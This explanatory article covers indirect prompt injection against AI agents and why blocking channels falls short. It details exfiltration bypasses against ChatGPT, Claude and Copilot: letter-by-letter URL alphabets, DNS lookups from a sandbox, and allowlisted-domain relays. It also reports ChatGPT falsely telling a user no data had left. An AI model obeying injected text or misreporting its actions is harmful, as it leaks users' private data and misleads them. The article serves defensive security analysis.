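# Why blocking attack channels does not stop injected instructions

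## How a model comes to follow instructions in what it reads

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot. The attacker gives the model text containing instructions that neither the developer nor the user meant it to follow. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types this text into the chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in a web page, email or file that the model later reads while working for someone else, usually on a routine request such as a summary.

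Indirect injection has become the bigger worry because many of these products are now agents, models that can use tools to open web pages, read mail, run code or send messages. A misled agent can forward somebody's mail, not just write a silly answer. Vendors often respond to a published attack by blocking the route it used, such as a link format or an unlisted web domain. How much that helps depends on how a model takes in text.

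The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types a database command into an ordinary form field and the site pastes it into a command of its own. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database through separate slots, so that the database never runs the text as part of the command. The independent researcher Simon Willison saw the similarity in September 2022 and proposed the term. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, recounts this history and notes that a language model, unlike a database, has no second slot.

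### One sequence of tokens

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time from everything that came before. The application around the model builds a single sequence from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, the user's request, and whatever the tools have fetched. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, trace the vulnerability to injected instructions to this mixing of text. Ordinary programs have separate inputs for separate kinds of data, whereas an agent holds trusted and untrusted text in a single memory with the same privilege.

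Developers put markers between the parts of the sequence, and training teaches models to give the developer's part more weight. But the markers are only more tokens, and the extra weight is a learned tendency. No mechanism discards a command because it arrived in the wrong part.

A user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's twelve emails. One is a garden club newsletter. At the bottom, its writer asks any AI assistant reading it to end its summary with a line about tulips.

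1. The application opens the sequence with the developer's instructions and adds the user's request.
2. The model produces a tool call, a line of structured text that names the mail tool and the messages to fetch.
3. Ordinary software runs the call and appends all twelve messages to the sequence. The tulip request now sits in the same stream as the developer's instructions.
4. The model generates the summary with everything in view. It may treat the tulip sentence as something to report (the garden club wants assistants to mention tulips) or as something to do.
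5. In the second case the summary ends with tulips, and the user may never find out why.

The mail tool fetched the mail as designed, and the garden club was entitled to send it. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that these models are useful because they follow instructions written in plain language, and that they do so whether or not the instructions came from their operator. They also behave a little differently from run to run, so a model might follow the instructions in the newsletter on one run and ignore them on the next.

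Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a real test that was about as harmless. He gave two assistants, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. One version contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software would extract. Both assistants solved it, even though they had noticed something odd about the document.

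### Ways in and ways out

An entry channel is a route by which an attacker's text reaches the model. An exit channel is a route by which data or effects leave the system once the model has been misled. In the tulip example, the entry channel is the mailbox, and the only output is an odd sentence on the user's screen.

An agent in 2026 takes in text through many channels, most obviously web pages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns that used them. The operators first raised their pages in search rankings so that agents would find them, then put instructions in parts of the pages that humans don't see. One page was disguised as software documentation and ran a payment scam. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen web text meant to get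 an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

Email can also carry injected instructions, and a single message can target both a person and an AI assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The message contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden text that could make the inbox assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. The sample came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that judge mail by the sender's reputation.

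Models also read text in places that people seldom think of as reading matter. Comments in code are notes that computers skip when they run a program, but a model reads them like any other text. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found 318 injections in JavaScript comments on the public web. Tool descriptions, in which a tool's author briefly explains what it does, enter the same sequence as everything else, so a dishonest author can put instructions there. Images can also contain text. Rijo describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which instructions in a screenshot reached an agent that had never parsed the page itself.

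Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to try to add hidden instructions to an assistant's stored memory, the notes it keeps from one conversation to the next. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, a single click can influence its answers in later conversations.

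Injected instructions can also enter through the output of a genuine tool. In December 2026 the Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud acknowledged that its official command-line tool had returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to supply the user's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's operating instructions. The company called this a measure against automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no sign that any agent complied. The developer who noticed the messages checked the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, so a rule that trusted that domain would have let the text through.

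Injected instructions don't need a special format. Microsoft, describing its defences, notes that a plain text file is enough and that the risk exists whenever an attacker controls part of the model's input.

The same Microsoft description covers several ways to move private data out, which is called exfiltration. A model can produce an image link whose address contains the stolen data, and the user's browser sends that data to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image. The model can also produce an ordinary link that sends the data if the user clicks it, or use a tool to write the data somewhere public. Even whether the agent calls a tool can leak one bit to someone watching. Injected instructions can also have effects other than leaking data, such as sending a phishing message from the user's own account or running a command with the user's permissions.

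Willison identified three conditions for data theft, which he called the lethal trifecta: the agent can access private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. For example, an agent that reads hostile web pages can't leak private files if it has no access to them or no way to send them out.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that deletes files on a stranger's instructions can do damage without any outside communication. Sometimes the user carries out the harmful step. In one of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contains a hidden block telling the assistant to add a fake priority task to its summary, asking the employee to change a vendor's payment details. An employee who believes the summary then wires the money. A link filter would not catch this attack because it uses no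 link.

Repairs have usually targeted only one of the three conditions, the ability to send data out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated data theft between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude's iOS app and Microsoft Copilot. He writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route the data took out. This is a sensible first move because it stops the demonstrated theft within days, without anyone having to solve the problem that instructions and data reach the model in a single sequence, but it leaves the model as easy to mislead as before.

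### Where a defence can sit

Locking down an exit is an example of channel control, a rule on one entry or exit channel. The rule can be a blocklist, which forbids only what is on it, or an allowlist, which permits only what is on it. A mail program that refuses images from ten known bad domains uses a blocklist, and one that loads images only from the company's own servers uses an allowlist.

Another defence is text screening, which cleans the material before the model reads it, for example by stripping invisible characters or running a classifier to detect attacks. A model-level defence trains the model to be less likely to follow instructions it finds in what it reads. Because the model will still sometimes be misled, a system-level defence limits what the agent can do afterwards, for instance by requiring a person to approve every payment.

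Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, from probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. A rule against loading outside images is deterministic, but its guarantee covers only images. A detector can catch attacks from many channels, but it is probabilistic because it may miss any given attack.

The usual measure of probabilistic defences is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A small rate can be misleading because attackers can try many times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is why Willison criticises products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he considers "very much a failing grade" in web security.

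The rate also depends on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. A static test runs a fixed set of attack texts against every defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows or probes the particular defence and adjusts the text until something gets through, as real attackers can. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated search to find working texts, yet defence papers and benchmarks still tested mainly against hand-written templates, and they warn of a "false sense of security". Microsoft has run a public contest for adaptive attacks, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 participants attacked defended systems and produced over 370,000 prompts that others can study.

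### How common the attacks are in 2026

Injected instructions are rare on the public web, and most have nothing to do with theft. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches by a partly manual process. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Four fifths came from the sites' own operators, and the main target was scrapers. Much of the text is meant to make a scraper output rubbish, forbid reuse of the content, or test whether a visitor is a bot. Adding two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which 13 were attempts to obtain data. These are minimum figures because the search missed any wording outside its list.

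They also tested 100 of these texts on 13 models told to summarise the page. Commercial closed models followed the injected instruction in 0.6% of runs. Small open models followed it in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, without the markup that shows a passage was hidden. In six runs the model identified the injection but still complied, much like Howard's assistants.

Those texts are old and crude, and the task is simple. StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark that Rijo describes, tested two web agents against deliberate attacks, and indirect injection succeeded between about 42% and 68% of the time. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that the success rate in the wild is low in large part because the attacks are poor.

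Other scans found similar results. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched 217 million web responses for messages to AI agents in the technical lines a server sends before a page. She found 7,959 sites with such messages and only 30 injection attempts. Google found little sophistication in its own scan, but detections in the malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and it expects attacks to grow in both scale and sophistication.

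Incident records are harder to interpret. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first on its 2026 list for language model applications. Yet Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. The data covered 7,714 incidents, according to Cyber Security News, and practitioners' votes carried about three quarters of the weight. OWASP says few clean exploits reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop injection. That may be right, but the count would also be low if most attackers had not yet started using injection, which is closer to Google's interpretation.

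None of the web scans covers mailboxes, shared drives or company chat, where the private data is. The best evidence for those comes from attacks that researchers have demonstrated on particular products. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot are the most useful cases because outsiders published attacks, the vendors added blocks, and other people then tested the blocks. This record is biased towards failures, since hardly anyone writes up a link rule that worked. The history of spam filtering and antivirus software helps correct for this because it covers decades of blocking against opponents who adapt, and includes some successes.

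## Checking web addresses: ChatGPT and Claude, 2023 to 2026

A web address, or URL, names a server and a page or file on it, sometimes followed by extra values called parameters. The server receives the whole address and usually logs it, so an image link can carry private data to an attacker even if no image exists at the address.

OpenAI and Anthropic both check web addresses before their assistants open them. OpenAI has changed its rule several times since 2023, usually after someone bypassed the old one.

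### url_safe, December 2023

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the image leak to OpenAI in early April 2023. According to the blog's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI had no bug bounty programme at the time and showed little interest in fixing the flaw. Rehberger also reported it to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw. Microsoft generally stopped images from loading there in May, and OpenAI acted in December.

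Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the new check, called url_safe. When a reply contained an image, ChatGPT's web app first sent the image's address to an OpenAI server and loaded the image only if the server returned "safe".

OpenAI did not explain how the server decided. Rehberger guessed that it might look addresses up in Bing's search index. The security company Tenable later experimented with the check and reported in *HackedGPT* (2025) that the result seemed to depend on the domain's reputation, the subdomain, the parameters and the conversation so far. This suggests that url_safe tested whether an address looked trustworthy, which makes sense if stolen data is always inside the address, where a check might detect it.

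Private data can leak without appearing in a web address, as Rehberger showed the morning he noticed the fix. He tried 36 addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, each leading to a small image. Nine passed the check. The address of an image called "a" contains nothing private, but a request for it tells the server's owner that the model picked "a". Rehberger extracted the word "hi" with two requests. He could not work out why the check allowed the image for "a" but not the one for "d".

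The check also did not run in the iPhone app yet. OpenAI had built it into the web app, so every other app needed its own copy.

Some holes in url_safe stayed open for months. In October 2024 Rehberger reported that it approved whole domains, including one where anyone can rent storage and read the access logs. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how he used that hole in 2025 to extract a user's chat history. In December 2024 Tenable reported that url_safe always approved Bing's own links, including the redirect link that Bing creates for each page in its index. Nobody can alter those links, so Tenable had Bing index one page per letter and used the links to spell out words, much as Rehberger had done a year before. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) lists six requests for an update, the last on 4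 March 2025, and no fix. According to Rehberger, OpenAI tightened url_safe around August 2025 and stopped the attacks he had demonstrated.

### ShadowLeak and the ban on altered addresses

In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their mailbox. The agent opens web pages from OpenAI's own servers, whereas the earlier leaks all needed the user's browser or app to load something.

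Researchers at the security company Radware used this difference in an attack they called ShadowLeak. Radware's *ShadowLeak* explains that the attacker first sends an email containing instructions the recipient may not be able to see. When the user later asks Deep Research to go through the day's mail, the agent reads the attacker's email, finds an employee's name and home address in another message, adds them to a web address on the attacker's server, and opens it. Nothing appears on the user's screen. Radware saw no restriction comparable to url_safe on the web addresses this tool could open. An employer's list of permitted sites would not have blocked the request, because it never crossed the employer's network.

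The model refused plain requests to send personal data, and sometimes searched for the attacker's address online instead of opening it. Deep Research displayed parts of its reasoning, so the researchers could mount a fully adaptive attack, seeing what had stopped each attempt and rewriting the email accordingly. They made the task look official, told the agent to retry after failures, and had it encode the data first so that the request contained no readable personal details. Radware reports a 100% success rate for the final email, but doesn't give the number of runs. Its shorter summary, also titled *ShadowLeak* (2025), reports a rate of roughly half for a simple instruction and a plain address.

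Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September.

According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the fix was a new rule that ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as it had received it, and would refuse to add parameters even when explicitly told to. A good argument for this rule is that the attacker writes the email before knowing the secret, so an address copied unchanged from the email can't contain the secret.

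### ZombieAgent and the prepared alphabet

The argument holds for a single address, but an email can contain many. On 26 September 2025, Zvika Babo of Radware reported an attack that gave ChatGPT a prepared address for each letter and digit, plus one for the space. The injected instructions told the model to find private information and open the addresses that spelled it out. ChatGPT copied every address exactly, as the rule required, but the order in which it opened them revealed the information.

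Requests can reach a server out of order, which would scramble the spelling, so Radware prepared a separate set of addresses for each position. The letter "a" in first place had a different address from "a" in second place.

This was the trick from Rehberger's blog post of December 2023, published 21 months before the attack was reported to OpenAI. Bugcrowd, the company that handles OpenAI's bug reports, reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. After Radware made the attack public on 8 January, Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) likewise presented ZombieAgent as a way around the fix for ShadowLeak.

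ZombieAgent also bypassed a rule about ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used a connected service such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and the service afterward. Radware planted instructions in memory through a shared file. From then on, ChatGPT read its memory at each message, fetched the attacker's email from the mailbox, and leaked data before it answered.

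### The public-index rule, January 2026

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI explained its current approach in a blog post and a technical paper. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) starts with an alternative, an allowlist of well-known websites, and gives two reasons for not relying on it. First, many respectable sites offer redirects, so a link can begin on a trusted domain and end on the attacker's server, as Tenable's Bing links had done. Second, people visit far more sites than any such list would hold, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings, and users who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

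OpenAI's rule checks the exact address instead of the domain. Before an agent loads an address on its own, the software checks whether OpenAI's crawler has already recorded that address. The crawler is a program that collects public web pages, as a search engine does, and has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts.

- If it has, the agent loads the page or image automatically.
- If it hasn't, the system tells the agent to try another site, or shows the user a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

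A web address that the crawler found independently of a conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from that conversation. The rule therefore blocks the method ShadowLeak used, since a web address containing someone's home address would not be in the index. It also makes ZombieAgent harder, because the attacker must first publish a page for each letter and get OpenAI's crawler to record those pages. Rehberger believes ChatGPT also treats a web address typed by the user as safe for that chat.

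The rule's exact starting date is unclear. Rehberger thinks the paper describes the changes he noticed around August 2025, but ZombieAgent worked in late September. Either the rule did not yet cover the tool that Radware attacked, or Radware's pages were in the index. Radware gives the date of the December fix but does not say what it changed.

OpenAI says the rule aims only to prevent an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". It does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, or that the page contains no harmful instructions. For addresses outside the index, the last safeguard may be a warning, and OpenAI itself has raised the problem of users clicking through warnings.

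### How much a permitted address can still carry

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If an agent may open any one of N addresses on an attacker's site, its choice conveys up to log2(N) bits, even if every address looks harmless. That is one bit for two addresses and about 5.2 bits for 36.

A ten-digit phone number is one of ten billion possibilities, or about 33.2 bits. Dividing 33.2 by log2(N) and rounding up gives the smallest number of requests that can reveal it.

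| Addresses available | Bits per request | Requests for a ten-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 34 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 11 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 2 |

The row for nine addresses matches what Rehberger found open in December 2023. With 36 addresses, seven requests are needed, because six can encode only about 2.2 billion different numbers, which is too few, while seven can encode 78 billion.

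These are minimums. To use only seven requests, the model would have to convert the number to base 36, and it might make a mistake. Sending it one digit at a time takes ten requests. With 1,000 addresses, encoding the number is simpler because each address can stand for three digits, and the model only has to look up the right addresses.

Rehberger doubts that the attacker would have trouble getting 36 indexed addresses. Anyone with a fairly large blog probably has that many already, and a determined attacker could prepare thousands. He notes that OpenAI acknowledges this remaining leak in its paper.

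The leak is more serious for short secrets because they take fewer requests to send. At one character per request, an 1,800-character email takes 1,800 requests. With 1,000 addresses to choose from, the email still takes more than 900, but a six-digit login code takes only two. A single request can reveal whether a company is about to be bought, since the answer is one bit. The public-index rule therefore protects a mailbox far better than it protects a password reset code.

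Rehberger proposes that ChatGPT either keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it, or refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Either way, a second request for the same letter would not reach the attacker's server. Tenable noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT answered questions about a page it had opened earlier without fetching it again, so a similar limit may already have existed.

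Such limits would disrupt simple spelling, because most words and numbers repeat a character, but they would only slightly reduce how much data an attacker can send. Seven different addresses chosen in order from 36 can still form about 42 billion sequences, more than enough to encode any ten-digit number. Radware's method of numbering the positions avoids repeats altogether but needs 36 addresses per position, so a ten-character secret requires 360 pages in OpenAI's index instead of 36. This makes more work for the attacker and gives OpenAI more to notice, but a site with thousands of pages has enough.

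In 2023 Rehberger had also suggested capping the number of images in a reply. If each reply can load only one image, chosen from 1,000 addresses, leaking a ten-digit number takes four replies. A cap would help most against an attacker who gets only one reply. Tenable and Radware both planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data with every message, and an attacker who manages that can collect the number over several replies.

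### The case for the rules

The URL rules have made data theft much slower. ShadowLeak sent out a name and home address in a single request. After the ban on altered URLs, Radware needed a separate request for every character. In 2023, Rehberger said of url_safe that leaking data one letter at a time was slow and easier for the user to notice, and that OpenAI could look for the pattern in its logs. He calls the public-index rule "a significant improvement" but adds that the problem is not solved.

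Address checks also work without judging the text. In the ShadowLeak tests, the model stopped resisting once the researchers found the right pretext. A program that compares an address with an index gives the same result however persuasive the email is and whatever language it is in. OpenAI can improve the model without changing the rule.

Radware says its method makes the ban on altering links "ineffective". That is fair for a name or a short code but overstated for the contents of a mailbox, because sending one request per character loses most of the original attack's speed. Radware sells security products, as do Tenable and Check Point, whose findings come up below, and its posts on these attacks invite readers to try its protection for AI agents. These commercial interests are a reason to discount the three companies' strong wording and success rates. The mechanisms are better supported,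 since Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent and OpenAI repaired the flaws. The thefts were all demonstrations by researchers.

Applying a good rule everywhere is a harder problem for OpenAI. Rehberger, who has faced this difficulty in his own security work, warns that some of its developers may not know about the URL check and may build features without it. This had already happened with the iPhone app in 2023 and Deep Research in 2025.

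### A leak that used no web page

ChatGPT can write and run Python code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The code runs in a container, an isolated computing environment that OpenAI had cut off from the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) confirms that direct connections failed, but the container could still look up domain names.

The domain name system, or DNS, translates a site's name into its numeric address. If the nearest DNS server doesn't have the answer, the query is passed on until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner controls that server and can see each name that arrives. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore have the container look up a made-up name under it that contains stolen data. The lookup delivers the data even if no page exists and nobody opens a connection.

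OpenAI's URL rule did not apply here, because ChatGPT never fetched a URL. Each lookup could also carry much more data than a page request. A full domain name can run to about 250 characters, enough to hold a ten-digit number many times over, whereas sending that number with 36 indexed pages took at least seven requests.

The model operated as if the container could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer to an outsider, and ChatGPT showed the user no warning. Check Point built a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. When a test user uploaded lab results and described symptoms, the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. The user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, and ChatGPT replied that it had not.

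The researchers used DNS replies, which travel back along the same path, to send commands into the container and run them there, outside the model's safety checks. In these tests, the malicious instructions came from a prompt the user pasted in or from the custom version's setup rather than from an email or web page, but data can leave through DNS in the same way wherever the instructions come from.

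OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished the fix on 20 February 2026, about three weeks after publishing its post on link safety.

### Claude's page-fetching tool, July 2026

OpenAI's rule depends on whether an address is public, while Anthropic's rule for Claude depends on how the address got into the conversation. In ordinary chats, Claude may have memories of earlier conversations, and it has a tool called web_fetch for opening pages, which together make up Willison's lethal trifecta. According to *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026), web_fetch could open an address only if the user had typed that exact address or Claude's search tool had returned it. If injected text told Claude to attach the user's answers to an address and open it, the software would block the request every time. Willison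 had been impressed by the design.

Ayush Paul discovered that the tool also accepted addresses from links on pages it had already fetched. An attacker could therefore supply addresses by putting links on a page. Paul built a site that claimed assistants had to identify their user, and had Claude look for the user's profile by following links one letter at a time. The site showed this text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking it would have seen nothing odd. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

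The method resembles ZombieAgent, except that the site generated its links as Claude browsed, and each page led to a further set. Every address could therefore be new and record the letters chosen so far, so neither caching nor a ban on repeat visits would have interfered with the attack.

OpenAI's index would have blocked this leak. To leak an eight-letter name through such a tree of links, an attacker would need the crawler to have already recorded every possible branch. The last level alone would have 26 to the eighth power, or about 209 billion, pages, so the attacker would have to go back to a small fixed alphabet of pages.

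Anthropic removed the exception, so web_fetch no longer follows links it finds on fetched pages. The company said it had already identified the problem internally, and it paid Paul no bounty. The change makes the tool less useful for research, which ordinarily involves following links from one page to the next. A smaller leak also remains possible in principle. If search results include several of an attacker's pages and Claude can choose which to open, the attacker can learn something from its choice.

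### Lockdown Mode and the preview window

OpenAI announced a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for business customers on 13 February and extended it to personal accounts on 4 June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). In this mode ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This removes the leak calculated above. The model can still choose among a thousand pages, but the attacker's server receives no request that reveals the choice.

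Lockdown Mode switches off or limits live web access, images in replies, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services and file downloads. OpenAI says most people don't need it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, likes the feature and quotes OpenAI's warning on its help page that injected instructions can still turn up in a stored page or an uploaded file and distort the answer. Willison also infers that if some users need this mode, ChatGPT in its default settings does not reliably stop a determined data thief.

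Check Point also found a way to bypass Lockdown Mode. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the flaw was in a feature that previews web pages inside a chat. ChatGPT ran each preview in a sandbox, a restricted area meant to keep the previewed code from contacting outside servers without the user's consent. ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups. Code in a frame nested inside the preview could therefore open a pop-up that was not subject to the sandbox's restrictions. In the desktop app, this allowed data theft without a click. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and the details were published on 5 November.

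A week before that, the security firm Parameter Labs had described a separate bug in the same preview feature. An attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation, send someone the link, and take over that person's account if they opened the preview. On 8 September, Check Point Research had reported finding a covert channel through the sandbox between different users' ChatGPT accounts.

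## Trusting domains: Microsoft Copilot and other assistants

OpenAI's check on ChatGPT and Anthropic's on Claude both examine the whole web address. Microsoft's check on its Copilot assistants has only compared the domain with a list of trusted domains. Several other companies use similar lists, and researchers have got past them by finding a trusted domain that would pass on or store the stolen data.

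### The browser's list

A website can send the browser a content security policy (CSP) with a page. The policy lists the servers from which the page may load images, scripts and other material, and the browser blocks material from any other server. *Content Security Policy (CSP)*, a guide for web developers, gives the example of a page on example.com that may load material only from its own server. If that page includes a logo stored on images.example.com, the browser blocks it. A wildcard entry such as `*.example.com` permits every server whose name ends in `.example.com`.

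The policy suits the image leak, because the browser blocks a request to an unlisted server however the attacker misled the model.

Microsoft introduced such a policy for Bing Chat, the forerunner of Copilot, after Rehberger reported the image leak there on 8 April 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a comment or an advertisement on a web page could make the assistant send out a summary of the page and the conversation, along with any passwords on the page. On 15 June Microsoft told Rehberger that a fix was in place. His earlier attacks no longer worked, but the policy still permitted four Bing servers, which Bing Chat needed for tasks such as showing pictures it had generated.

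In September 2023 Rehberger got around a similar policy at Google. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* explains that the policy for Bard, Google's assistant at the time, permitted every server under google.com. Google also lets anyone run a small program on one of those servers. Rehberger wrote one that saved whatever it received to a document, then planted instructions that made Bard show an "image" from the program's address. Because the policy permitted that address, the browser sent the request, with part of the user's conversation in it. Google fixed the flaw within a month but left the policy unchanged. Rehberger suspected that Google had started to filter data out of image addresses.

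### EchoLeak, control by control

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the version of Copilot for companies. Before it answers a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and adds what it finds to the model's input. An email from a stranger can therefore end up in the same input as confidential documents.

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, reported an attack on Microsoft Copilot called EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, the search could return that email, and Copilot's answer would leak the most sensitive item in view without the employee clicking anything. The researchers wrote a long email covering many topics that employees ask about, so that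 the search would be likely to return it.

Microsoft had several controls that should have stopped this.

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA, and runs a classifier meant to catch such text before it reaches the model. The classifier could recognise instructions aimed at an AI, but it missed the researchers' instructions, which were written as if to the employee and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia points out that such instructions could pass for an ordinary request to a colleague, and that good training examples of real attacks are scarce.

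Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that software turns into formatted text. Before showing an answer, Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites. It recognised links in the usual form, where the address directly follows the link's text, but missed those that used a label to refer to an address on a separate line. An employee who clicked one of the missed links would have sent the data to the attacker.

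*Piloting Edge Copilot*, Kokatsu's slides from a 2024 security conference, had already shown this gap in the Copilot sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser. The sidebar's content security policy blocked outside images, and ordinary links did not appear, but links in the alternative notation did.

An attacker who used an image instead of a link would not need the user to click. The software that removed links also missed images written in the alternative notation, so they stayed in the answer. But the content security policy stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server.

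The researchers now needed a permitted server that would pass the request on. Ravia prints the list of permitted servers, which has 29 distinct entries, 11 of them with wildcards. One wildcard covers SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company websites. Each SharePoint customer gets its own subdomain, so an attacker can get a permitted one by becoming a customer. The researchers found a SharePoint function that fetches material from any address it is given, but the employee first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

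An attacker could also extract the secret through a Teams address, which required no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy permitted. The Teams server then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the secret, and the attacker could read it in their own server's log. Willison (2025) describes the Teams address as an open redirect, meaning that it would send the browser on to another site. Ravia says instead that the browser would not have followed a redirect when loading an image, so a Microsoft server had to make the second request. The policy could not block that request because it applies only to the browser.

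Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, and a citation to the email might have made the employee suspicious. The email asked its reader never to mention it, giving compliance as the reason, and Copilot did not cite it.

In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public reports, Reddy and Gujral (2025) date Microsoft's first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral conclude that the classifier, the link removal and the policy each failed under modest pressure. That is fair, but the classifier is harder to repair than the other two. A programmer can add a missing link notation to the link removal in an afternoon, and an administrator can delete a server from the policy's list, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to phrase an injected instruction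 as a request to an employee, which the classifier would need to recognize.

### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

The security company Varonis published three more attacks on Copilot in 2026. All three start when the victim clicks a genuine Microsoft link that opens Copilot with a prompt already filled in, much like the "Summarize with AI" buttons that companies used to plant instructions in an assistant's memory. Copilot then runs the prompt as if the user had typed it. Because the link leads to Microsoft's own site, tools that judge links by their domain would normally let it through. Trust in domains therefore also helps attackers deliver their instructions.

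The Reprompt attack affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot, and Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. Copilot Personal could open web pages, and a safeguard removed private data from a web address before Copilot requested it. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) found that the safeguard covered only the first request, so the attack's prompt told Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, the safeguard removed the phrase from the first request, but the second request delivered it. Taler suspects that Microsoft limited the check to save time.

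The attacker's server could also reply to each request with a further question, such as where the user lived or what the last conversation was about, so someone inspecting the original link would not have learned what information the attacker meant to take.

In that leak, Copilot requested the attacker's address directly rather than through a trusted domain. A programming mistake allowed this by making the check run once instead of every time.

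SearchLeak, published in June 2026, combined a mistake of that sort with a failure of domain trust. It affected the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product EchoLeak had hit. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how Microsoft's software made images in an answer harmless by marking the answer as code, which the browser displays as plain text. But the software did this only after the answer was complete, while the browser displayed the answer piece by piece and requested each image as soon as the image's code arrived. The browser had therefore already sent the request when the software marked the answer as code.

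Programmers call this a race condition, a kind of bug much older than language models. Microsoft could fix it by cleaning each piece before the browser displays it, without changing the model or the list of domains.

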